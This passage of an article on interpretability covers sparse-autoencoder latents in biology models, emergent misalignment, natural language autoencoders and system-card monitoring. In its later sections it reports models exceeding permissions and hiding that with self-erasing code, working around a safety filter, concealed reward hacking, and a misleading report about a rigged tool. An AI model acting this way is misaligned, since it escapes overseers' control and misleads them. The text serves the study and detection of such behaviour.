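A pattern can pass all of these tests and still represent something people already know. This is hard to check in a language model, because nobody has an official list of the concepts in text, and the labels in feature catalogues mostly come from other language models. But biologists have spent decades classifying proteins and genes for their own purposes, and researchers can automatically score a biological model's latents against these classifications and count how many match. The classifications are incomplete, though, so a latent without a match may still represent something familiar.

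### Proteins, cells and what biologists record about them

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. ESM-2, the model family in several of the studies below, was trained to predict amino acids hidden at random in natural sequences. Its training data included no information about what the proteins do. That information is in databases such as Swiss-Prot, where expert curators record findings from experiments and published research. Many of their annotations apply to a particular stretch of the chain, such as a site that binds zinc, or a domain, which is a section with its own structure or function. Researchers can therefore check, one amino acid at a time, whether a latent is active where the annotation applies.

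Single-cell models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells, with each gene treated as a token. Geneformer receives a cell's genes in order of activity, while scGPT receives the measured levels. The usual reference taxonomy for these models is the Gene Ontology, which links genes to terms for biological processes, such as "mitochondrion organization".

### Scoring a latent against an annotation

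The usual score for a match is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a latent's active positions that have the annotation. Recall is the share of annotated positions where the latent is active.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a set of proteins has 100 zinc-binding sites and a latent is active on exactly those sites, but curators have annotated only 20 of them. Recall is 20/20 = 1, but precision is 20/100 = 0.2, so F1 is 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. At the common threshold of 0.5, this latent has no match, although all its activations are on real zinc-binding sites. A latent that was active only on the 20 annotated sites would have an F1 of 1, despite missing the other 80.

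More generally, if curators have annotated a share $c$ of the real sites, a perfect latent scores $2c/(1 + c)$, which reaches 0.5 only if they have annotated at least a third of the sites.

Broad annotations can also make a good latent score badly. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) describes a latent that is active on two particular amino acids in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. The latent had perfect precision on the test proteins but a recall of only 0.011, for an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall by domain, counting a whole domain as found if the latent was active anywhere inside it, which raised this latent's recall to 1. The adjustment is reasonable, but a match may then show only where a latent is active, not what it responds to there.

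### Neurons, latents and shuffled weights

Simon and Zou applied this score to an ESM-2 model with 8 million parameters and six layers of 320 neurons. They trained an SAE with 10,240 latents on each layer and took 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot. They used 25,000 proteins to find matches and another 25,000 to check them, and required an F1 above 0.5 on both sets. The table gives the highest counts for any layer, taken from their preprint.

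| Units compared with Swiss-Prot | Units with a match | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 46 | 15 |
| SAE latents | 2,548 | 143 |
| SAE latents, model with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

The gap between 46 and 2,548 is partly due to there being more latents than neurons. The 46 neurons are 14 per cent of a layer, and Simon and Zou say elsewhere that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20 per cent of the latents. (2,548 would be a quarter of a layer's latents, so some latents may have been counted once for each concept they match.) The number of different concepts is better evidence that SAEs find more than neurons do.

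This advantage did not come just from having more units to choose from, because the shuffled model's SAEs had as many latents and matched no Swiss-Prot concept. Hundreds of those latents did match individual types of amino acid, but like the single-token latents in randomised language models, they can arise from the input alone. A binding site depends on the surrounding sequence, so matching one is better evidence of learning than a good automatic label. However, the result may not hold for larger protein models, since Heap and colleagues' labelling scores failed mainly in the larger language models.

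Model size also affects how many concepts have a match. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar test with 476 concepts and 20,480 latents per SAE. Their two types of SAE matched 72 and 95 concepts in a model with 8 million parameters, and both matched 233 in a model with 3 billion. The matches in the larger model included about three-quarters of the domains but no more than 16 per cent of the motifs, which are short patterns in the sequence.

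Most latents in the larger model still had no match. The better of its two SAEs produced 2,677 pairs of latents and concepts, so at most 13 per cent of that SAE's latents matched a concept. A dictionary can therefore cover half of a taxonomy even when most of the dictionary's latents have no match.

### Known biology that the matching missed

Simon and Zou could explain some of the unmatched latents. When they grouped latents with similar decoder directions, one cluster had no Swiss-Prot labels. Its latents responded to glycosyltransferases, a well-known family of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Most of the proteins that activated one of these latents had a text description of this function but no annotated binding sites. The scoring used annotations of specific positions, so it could not use the descriptions.

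They also looked at proteins that strongly activated a latent but lacked the annotation it usually matched. One latent marks a single amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. The remaining protein's sequence looked very similar to the others around the active position, and InterPro, which combines several protein databases, lists a Nudix motif for it. InterPro also confirmed a protein-cutting domain, peptidase S1, that was missing from another Swiss-Prot entry. In both cases, InterPro confirmed that the protein contained the structure, but not that the latent was active at the structure's location. These are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often an apparent false positive is really a missing annotation.

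Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each of 1,200 randomly sampled latents and use the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the latent. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. The accuracy of Claude's predictions for a latent was almost unrelated to how well the latent matched Swiss-Prot (a correlation of 0.11), so many latents without a good match are still easy to describe. But Claude used the proteins' Swiss-Prot records, including the text, both to write the descriptions and to make the predictions. Its success suggests that the relevant knowledge was often in the database, in a form the F1 test could not use.

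Other gaps exist because biologists have not yet identified every motif. Identifying one by experiment is slow, and according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database had only about 350 entries in 2025. A latent could easily represent a real motif that is missing from the database.

### Unannotated latents in single-cell models

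*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), an atlas of Geneformer and scGPT, reports the largest count of unmatched latents in single-cell models. Kendiukhov trained an SAE on every layer of both models and listed the 20 genes that activated each latent most strongly. A latent counted as annotated if these genes included more members of some known group than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of tests. The groups came from the Gene Ontology and four other databases.

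Suppose a pathway contains 100 of 2,000 genes. A random list of 20 genes would include one of them on average, and the chance of including six or more is about 0.0003. A latent could therefore count as annotated with a pathway even if 14 of its top 20 genes were not in that pathway. This rule is looser than requiring an F1 above 0.5, yet it left a large share of the latents without an annotation.

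| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Live latents in all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Annotated overall | 52% | 31% |
| Unannotated, range across layers | 41–55% | 66–71% |

The two models are not directly comparable, because Geneformer's activations came from a single laboratory cell line and scGPT's from immune, kidney and lung cells.

Kendiukhov tested whether the unannotated latents in four of Geneformer's layers were noise, first by grouping those that shared many of their top 20 genes. Only 2 to 3 per cent formed clusters. Some of these clusters contained genes for ribosomal proteins or for assembling parts of the mitochondrion. Both are familiar subjects in biology, so the annotation may have missed at least a few matches.

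The other test was whether unannotated latents are active together with annotated ones. For latents $i$ and $j$, Kendiukhov calculated the pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i, j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i, j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

where $P(i, j)$ is the share of positions on which both are active. If each latent is active on 1 per cent of positions, they should coincide on 0.01 per cent by chance. If they coincide on 0.08 per cent, eight times as often, the PMI is 3. An algorithm then divided the network of strongly linked latents into modules, and between 95 and 98.5 per cent of the unannotated latents belonged to a module that also contained annotated ones.

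Kendiukhov gives three reasons for caution in treating this as evidence that the unannotated latents represent biology. Each layer had only 6 to 12 modules, which contained 96 to 99.5 per cent of all latents, so sharing a module with an annotated latent was almost unavoidable. Latents may also be active together because of shared statistical properties, such as a preference for highly active genes. And Kendiukhov did not test the unannotated latents by altering genes in cells and checking whether the latents responded as expected. Kendiukhov therefore concludes that most unannotated latents are "not random noise" and leaves open whether they are biologically meaningful.

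Even the modest conclusion depends mostly on the links between latents, which had to be stronger than in shuffled data. The percentage of unannotated latents that belong to modules adds little support, because it is about the same as for latents in general. Training an SAE on a randomised Geneformer would show whether such modules also appear when Geneformer itself is untrained.

An annotation can also make a model seem to have learned more than it has. When researchers suppressed individual genes in cells, 92 of 100 suppressions affected at least one Geneformer latent. But of 48 genes that regulate others, suppressing only 3 changed latents associated with their known targets, though the true number may be higher because the database of known targets is incomplete. Kendiukhov concludes that the model represents which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control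 which.

Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, warn that matching latents to pathways can find only what biologists have already organised, and may miss other signals. They therefore used the Gene Ontology alongside an expert's judgement. Some of their latents represented a type of cell, such as muscle cells, rather than a process. To find the genes responsible for a latent, they took a cell that activated it and the most similar cell that did not. They then replaced one gene's level at a time in the first cell with its level in the second, and measured how the latent's activity changed. An immunologist studied the resulting gene lists for a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which.

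The latents were easier to interpret than the neurons, but nearly half of the latents made no sense to the immunologist or matched no Gene Ontology process. Claye and colleagues suggest that current biological knowledge may be too limited to explain some of these, but also that the immunologist needed resources their software did not yet include.

### A description for every latent

Language models can describe latents that no taxonomy covers. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub (2026) announced the release of ESMC, a newer family of protein models. Its most heavily studied SAE, for layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter model, has 16,384 latents, and AI agents wrote a description of each. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that the agents used GPT-5 and that the descriptions fall into 14 categories.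 The largest are structural motifs (3,096 latents), sites that bind other molecules (2,984) and domains (2,254). The 11 categories that Hu and colleagues name account for 98 per cent of the latents.

That is far more than Swiss-Prot covers in ESM-2, but the two figures measure different things. A latent can fail an F1 test, whereas an agent told to describe every latent will nearly always produce a description. A description in this kind of catalogue is therefore not evidence that the latent represents known biology, and researchers have to test whether it is accurate.

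Hu and colleagues mostly tested the latents rather than their descriptions. They trained a simple classifier to assign microbial enzymes to 161 official classes, using only which 64 latents were most active for each protein. It was right for 78.9 per cent of the test proteins, compared with 80.5 per cent for BLASTp, a standard tool that looks for similar known sequences. Adding the latents' strengths raised the classifier's accuracy to 85.6 per cent. BLASTp found no similar sequence for 123 of the 974 test proteins, but the classifier's top five guesses included the correct class for 62 per cent of those 123.

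The latents clearly contain information about what enzymes do. But the classifier did not use the descriptions, so it would have done equally well if the agents had mislabelled every latent. The descriptions of the most informative latents did fit the chemistry. For example, the best latent for recognising hydrolases, enzymes that use water to break chemical bonds, had a description of the arrangement of amino acids that many hydrolases use to do this. This is encouraging evidence for the descriptions, but it covers only a handful of the 16,384 latents.

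The number 16,384 is also a setting, not a count of the features in the model. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* lists SAEs of 8,192 to 131,072 latents for the same layer. In the larger ones, a latent for metal-binding sites might split into separate latents for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Biohub provides descriptions only for the version with 16,384 latents, so these narrower latents could have no match among the described ones.

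### Labels based on shape

A taxonomy of protein functions may also be the wrong kind of taxonomy for a latent that responds to shape. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, tried to describe ESM-2's latents by the local shape of the protein. For each position, they took a window of 21 amino acids and calculated 44 numbers, mostly about how the chain bends, twists and comes into contact with itself. They then trained a classifier for each latent to predict from these numbers where the latent would be active.

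They scored the predictions by PR-AUC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Since a typical latent was active on about 1 per cent of a protein's positions, random guessing scored about 0.01. They counted a latent as annotated if the classifier did significantly better on the real data than on versions of the data with the active positions shuffled. The last column below, calculated from their results, counts only latents with a PR-AUC above 0.3.

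| Layer | Significant match in InterPro, by position | Significant match with shape | Match with shape above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 84% | 4% |
| 4 | 61% | 93% | 17% |
| 6 | 68% | 94% | 8% |

Shape is therefore somewhat related to nearly every latent but describes few of them well. A PR-AUC of 0.05 can be significant when chance gives 0.01, but it would be a poor basis for a label. Setlur and colleagues recognise this and concentrate on latents with a PR-AUC above 0.3.

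The strong matches can add detail to existing labels. Four latents in layer 4 matched InterPro's entry for the "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but each was active on a different part of the domain. They would look like duplicates from the InterPro label alone, but that label is too broad to describe any of them precisely.

Shape labels can also apply to proteins with no annotations. Setlur and colleagues tested 50,000 families of proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples. In layer 6, about 16 per cent of the families had at least one latent whose activity the existing shape classifier predicted with a PR-AUC above 0.5. That standard is lenient because any one of thousands of latents could meet it. Only about 4 per cent of latents had a median score that high.

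The shapes mostly came from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, so a match could reflect something the two models have in common rather than a property of real proteins. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, and they checked a small number of cases against structures from experiments. Even a correct shape label does not establish the function, because the same bend or twist can occur in proteins that do different jobs.

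### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

A latent can match a known concept perfectly and still lead to a new hypothesis. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes work with Prima Mente, which developed a 7-billion-parameter model called Pleiades. The model learned from methylation, a chemical modification that affects how genes work, and from human DNA sequences, some of them from fragments that circulate in the blood. Prima Mente had used the model's activations to train a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from such fragments, with data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

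Goodfire trained an SAE on the model's last layer and estimated how much each latent contributed to the classifier's decisions. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. Fragment length is easy to measure and already appears in research on detecting cancer, so the concept was not new, but its link to Alzheimer's was unexpected.

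They tested the idea without the model. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 measures that were useful in at least 90 of the resamples. They then used these 11 in a logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, to identify patients in a separate group of 25 people.

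| Measures used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The fragment-length result is better than chance (0.5), but the intervals are very wide. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the top of the classifier's ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 13/156, or 0.08. The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap a lot, so the test does not establish that fragment length is the better measure. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests it was not detecting brain disease in general.

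Testing on a separate group makes it less likely that the 11 measures worked by luck, a serious concern with 2,478 candidates and 81 people. The test doesn't show why fragment length is informative. Goodfire acknowledges that length could reflect the disease or another difference between patients and controls, including how the samples were collected.

Both organisations also have an interest in a positive result, since Prima Mente developed the model and Goodfire was demonstrating its own interpretability tools. Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way. The evidence would be stronger if researchers with no stake in either company replicated the result using blood samples from other clinics.

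## What is done next with a pattern that passes the tests?

The Alzheimer's researchers could go straight from their nine latents to blood samples because each latent tracked something easy to measure. More often, a pattern passes the tests for artefacts and noise, but researchers can still only guess what it means. They then have to find out what activates it, how it affects the model's output and where the model learned it.

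### From examples to interventions

The researcher first reads weak examples as well as strong ones. A latent's strongest examples may all concern fraud while its weaker ones, which are often far more numerous, concern money in general. The researcher then writes a hypothesis that new text could contradict, such as "active on accusations of fraud but not on neutral reports about banks", collects both kinds of text, and predicts which will activate the latent. The choice of contrast matters because a latent for money in general would pass a test that compared fraud with gardening.

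The next step is to intervene. If $d$ is the pattern's direction, with a length of 1, steering and ablation change an activation $h$ as follows:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha d \qquad\quad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h \cdot d)\, d$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Ablation can remove more than the researcher intends. In the toy example from the first section, ablating "French recipes", (0.6, 0.8, 0), changes the activation from (3.1, 3.9, 0.2) to about (0.1, −0.1, 0.2). This almost erases the coordinates for French text and cooking. If the model then stopped writing in French, that would not show that it had a separate concept of French recipes.

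A large enough change to a model's activations in any direction disrupts the model, so researchers repeat the experiment with random directions. Random latents from the same dictionary are a stricter control, because learned directions tend to align with those in which activations vary most. Researchers can then trace which earlier parts of the model contribute to the pattern and which later parts depend on it, and search the training data for text from which the model could have learned the pattern.

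### How OpenAI singled out latent 10

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, follows most of this sequence. Betley and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team reproduced it with bad advice on single subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Nobody would have predicted this from the description "bad car advice", so the team searched for what had changed inside the model.

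They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They then ran 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour through the model before and after fine-tuning, and calculated the change in each latent's average activity:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and ranked the latents from largest increase to smallest. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 by adding the latent's direction at a fixed strength. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they tried a range of strengths and used the highest that kept incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less. The ten latents that remained caused misalignment in the original model, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it in the fine-tuned models.

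Latent 10 had the strongest effect. The latents are numbered by how much they increased during fine-tuning, and none of the nine that increased more than latent 10 was among the final ten. The rest of the final ten ranked between 31st and 573rd. If the team had read only the labels at the top of the ranking, they would have focused on latents with less influence on the behaviour.

### Why they called it the "toxic persona"

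Wang and colleagues first looked at web text, where latent 10 activated most strongly on quotations, mostly from morally questionable characters, such as two German servicemen joking about their wartime attacks. In a collection of real chats, it activated most strongly on passages that users had flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The tokens that the latent promotes most include "killing", "attackers" and "executions", but also "allot" and "/car". When the researchers amplified the latent, GPT-4o answered like a comic-book villain and said it wished for control over everyone's lives.

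All of this would also fit a latent for toxic language or for jailbreaks in general. To test whether latent 10 represented a character, the team collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary requests. The model o3-mini then separated the jailbreaks that told the assistant to adopt a transgressive persona from those that used other tricks, such as presenting a harmful request as historical research. The latent's peak activity distinguished persona jailbreaks from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93.

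The second result is more informative because it makes "jailbreaks in general" an unlikely label. Prompts with harmless characters, such as a pirate, would have tested whether "toxic" belongs in the label, and abusive text without a character would have tested whether "persona" does. The team also based its interpretation on the strongest examples, so the meaning of weak activity is less clear. Even in those examples, the most active tokens were often not the ones that made the passage toxic, so the latent seems to represent a property of a long passage rather than of particular words.

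Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning strengthens this latent. When the researchers amplified it in the original GPT-4o, the model became better at predicting every set of bad advice and worse at predicting nearly every set of good advice. So fine-tuning on bad advice can reduce its loss by making an existing toxic character more active. That character also has other behaviours, which would explain why the damage spreads beyond the subject of the training data.

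This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Amplifying latent 10 made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas amplifying latent 31, which represents sarcasm and satire, did reduce accuracy. No single latent reproduced the mix of misbehaviour seen in any fine-tuned model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes another cause besides the strengthening of bad characters. It reports that a misaligned model's repeated answers to the same question vary more, even within one persona, which a stronger toxic persona would not obviously explain.

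### Detection and repair

Among the models Wang and colleagues compared, the increase in latent 10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The latent also gave early warning when the team mixed good and bad training examples. It became noticeably more active with only 5 per cent bad data, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code. Latent 10 was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. This model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive than usual on other tests.

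However, the latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on text written by people, although some of these models gave a few malicious answers. The researchers suspect that these answers came from general incoherence. If so, low activity in latent 10 was the correct result, but a monitor that relied on it would have missed the malicious answers.

The search also depended on knowing the misbehaviour in advance, because both the ranking and the steering test used prompts that elicit it. When the team ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, latent 10 came 58th, three sarcasm latents were also in the top 100, and two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000. An investigator with no misbehaviour in mind could therefore have found latent 10 by reading the list, but would not have known what to measure when steering with it.

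The team easily repaired the model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it further on secure code, without using the latent. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. That makes 140 examples, though the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent misaligned, but latent 10 did not return to its original level. Some other kinds of misbehaviour persisted to some extent after 180 steps, so the main score may make the repair look more thorough than it was.

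### The same search in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. They improved the comparison by fine-tuning two copies of each model, one on harmful advice and the other on good advice about the same subject. Subtracting one copy's latent activity from the other's removes changes that come from the subject alone. For each subject, they then read the labels of the 200 latents whose activity had increased most and the 200 whose activity had decreased most. Most of these latents had no apparent connection with misalignment, so the team picked about 30 per model whose labels suggested one.

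They also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from those that had changed most. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. For steering, this is the average of each latent's best result in which no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent.

| Model | After harmful fine-tuning | Selected latents | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 2.2% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | 3.3% | 0.20% |
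| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 4.6% | 0.06% |

The averages for selected latents are low because only a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment, but some of those had very strong effects. In Gemma 3 27B, the fourth model, a latent active on attempts to make the assistant "evil" raised misalignment to 62 per cent, compared with 35 per cent from harmful fine-tuning.

Choosing latents by their labels could have missed an influential one with a vague or irrelevant label. The random sample makes this less likely, because it was drawn regardless of label and hardly any of its latents had an effect. As in GPT-4o, the size of a latent's increase was a poor predictor of its influence.

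Suppression was less predictable. Steering against one Gemma 2 latent reduced misalignment to about 1 per cent, but steering against the latents that had caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably repair the misaligned models. A latent that can produce a behaviour is therefore not necessarily responsible for it in a particular model.

### Looking for the source in training data

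Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kind of text that might have taught the models these personas. Because the models' training data is secret, they ranked a million web documents from an open corpus by how strongly each one activated the influential latents. The top documents had recurring themes of villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. But fine-tuning did change the models' behaviour after the team had a language model rewrite the same material as questions and answers, so either the question-and-answer form or the machine-written style must have contributed. The documents could still be a source of the personas, because a model may learn about villains from stories during its original training without starting to behave like one. However, the ranking only identifies text that activates a latent,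 which is weaker evidence than showing that a model trained without such text lacks the latent.

Developers can search the training data for examples that may have caused the pattern. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model's activations appeared to represent the user as Russian well before the prompt gave any plausible clue. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences, without a catalogue of known features. The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

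### Turning an activation into text and back

The tool is a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to make the average squared error small:

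$$\mathcal{L} = E\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

An NLA is an autoencoder like an SAE, but it has a paragraph of text between its two halves instead of a list of latents, so it can combine concepts in ways that no dictionary entry does.

The loss does not require the text to make sense, and in some early runs the verbaliser produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier style.

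After this first stage the NLAs explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and by the end of training they explained 60 to 80 per cent. Paraphrasing the texts, translating them into French or reordering their points reduced this figure only slightly, so the reconstructor must rely mainly on the texts' meaning rather than on a code hidden in the wording. The texts do not capture the remaining 20 to 40 per cent of the variance, which, as with SAEs, could contain many rare concepts.

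### What the texts have helped to find

Researchers can use an NLA to form a hypothesis and then check it with other methods. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each latent contributes to a particular output. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the question, and it influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

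Researchers can also edit an NLA's text and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction. In a contrived test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions implied a reward for even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, rebuilt the activation from both versions and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after steering with a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so it probably changed something the model used to choose its answer.

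The hardest test was an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The model learned of these flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools.

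This is a clear improvement, though the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The choice of layer also mattered, as explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer did not include the scoring system. It is also unclear where the NLA's information came from, because its verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model and so already had knowledge of the Oxford study in its weights. Whether a useful clue comes from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights makes little difference to an auditor, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what a particular activation represents.

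### When a wrong description rebuilds the right activation

NLA explanations often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation falsely stated that the passage named a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's general theme were true more often than specific ones, and that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak test of any single claim. The researchers could check these claims against the original passage, but they had no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

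Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective. A text may contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Suppose a model has a pattern for which no word exists, and the verbaliser writes "a lighthouse at dusk" whenever the pattern is active. The reconstructor can learn to produce the pattern from that phrase with little error, even though the pattern has nothing to do with lighthouses. A paraphrase such as "a beacon in the evening" might also work, so the tests for hidden codes might not expose the mistake.

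Some evidence suggests that a text can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose texts were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations, and Chalnev did not take the high figure as proof of good descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) accordingly judges separately whether each claim in a text is true of the activation.

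In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 rounds of training. All their measures of usefulness improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the texts became worse at revealing when a book was written and which method the model had used on a maths problem, though reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that training replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

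They also reduced false claims by rewarding factual accuracy in the last 50 rounds. When they applied the reward throughout training, the texts became vague. The reward covers only claims that a judge can verify, so it offers little direct help with a pattern that nobody can yet describe.

For such a pattern, an NLA will still produce fluent sentences in familiar words. The usual advice to trust broad themes over details may make the problem worse, because a recurring theme could be just the nearest familiar concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that models may be unable to put some of their information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor may not be able to state the trigger, even when other methods can detect it. A researcher can treat an NLA's text as a hypothesis, but must test it on new inputs, as they would a label for a latent.

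It may help to give the verbaliser only the difference between a model's activations before and after it was altered. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to keep a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from each altered model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. But these were ordinary words, so the result does not show that the method would work for an unfamiliar concept.

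### Combining the methods in a system card

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses SAE latents, steering and verbaliser texts together. To monitor training, Anthropic listed concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, and found matching latents. It flagged transcripts in which one of these latents was unusually active, had Claude group the transcripts, and reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

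In one case, an early version of the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, using code that erased itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave an innocent reason for the erasure, but latents labelled as strategic manipulation were active, and the verbaliser described a "cleanup to avoid detection". The agreement makes concealment more likely, though the two pieces of evidence are not independent, because both come from the model's activations on the same code. The verbaliser could have inferred a cover-up from that code, as a human reader would.

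The two methods sometimes gave conflicting results. In one case, a safety filter blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model wrote a workaround. Latents for policy violations and secrecy were active, but the verbaliser's texts described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents reflected the act of getting round a check and not a belief that doing so was wrong, although their labels alone could easily have suggested such a belief.

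Steering also suggested that a label can be incomplete. One latent, labelled "unsafe and risky code", was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Suppressing the latent made the model pursue its task by ordinary means, but amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model refused to continue more often. In some other situations, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour and stronger amplification reduced it, so a test at a single strength would have shown only one of these effects. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both a risky action and disapproval of it.

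The card warns that verbaliser texts may contain invented details. It treats a concept as well supported if the texts mention it consistently, especially at several tokens. That is reasonable, but the verbaliser could still make a systematic error, such as always describing a nameless pattern with the same wrong phrase. In another check, a probe for whether the model recognised that it was being tested agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's texts, although both flagged some of the same transcripts. The card's description of its methods gives no error rate for the latents' labels, but the card does print each latent's strongest examples and the tokens it promotes, so readers can judge some of the labels themselves.

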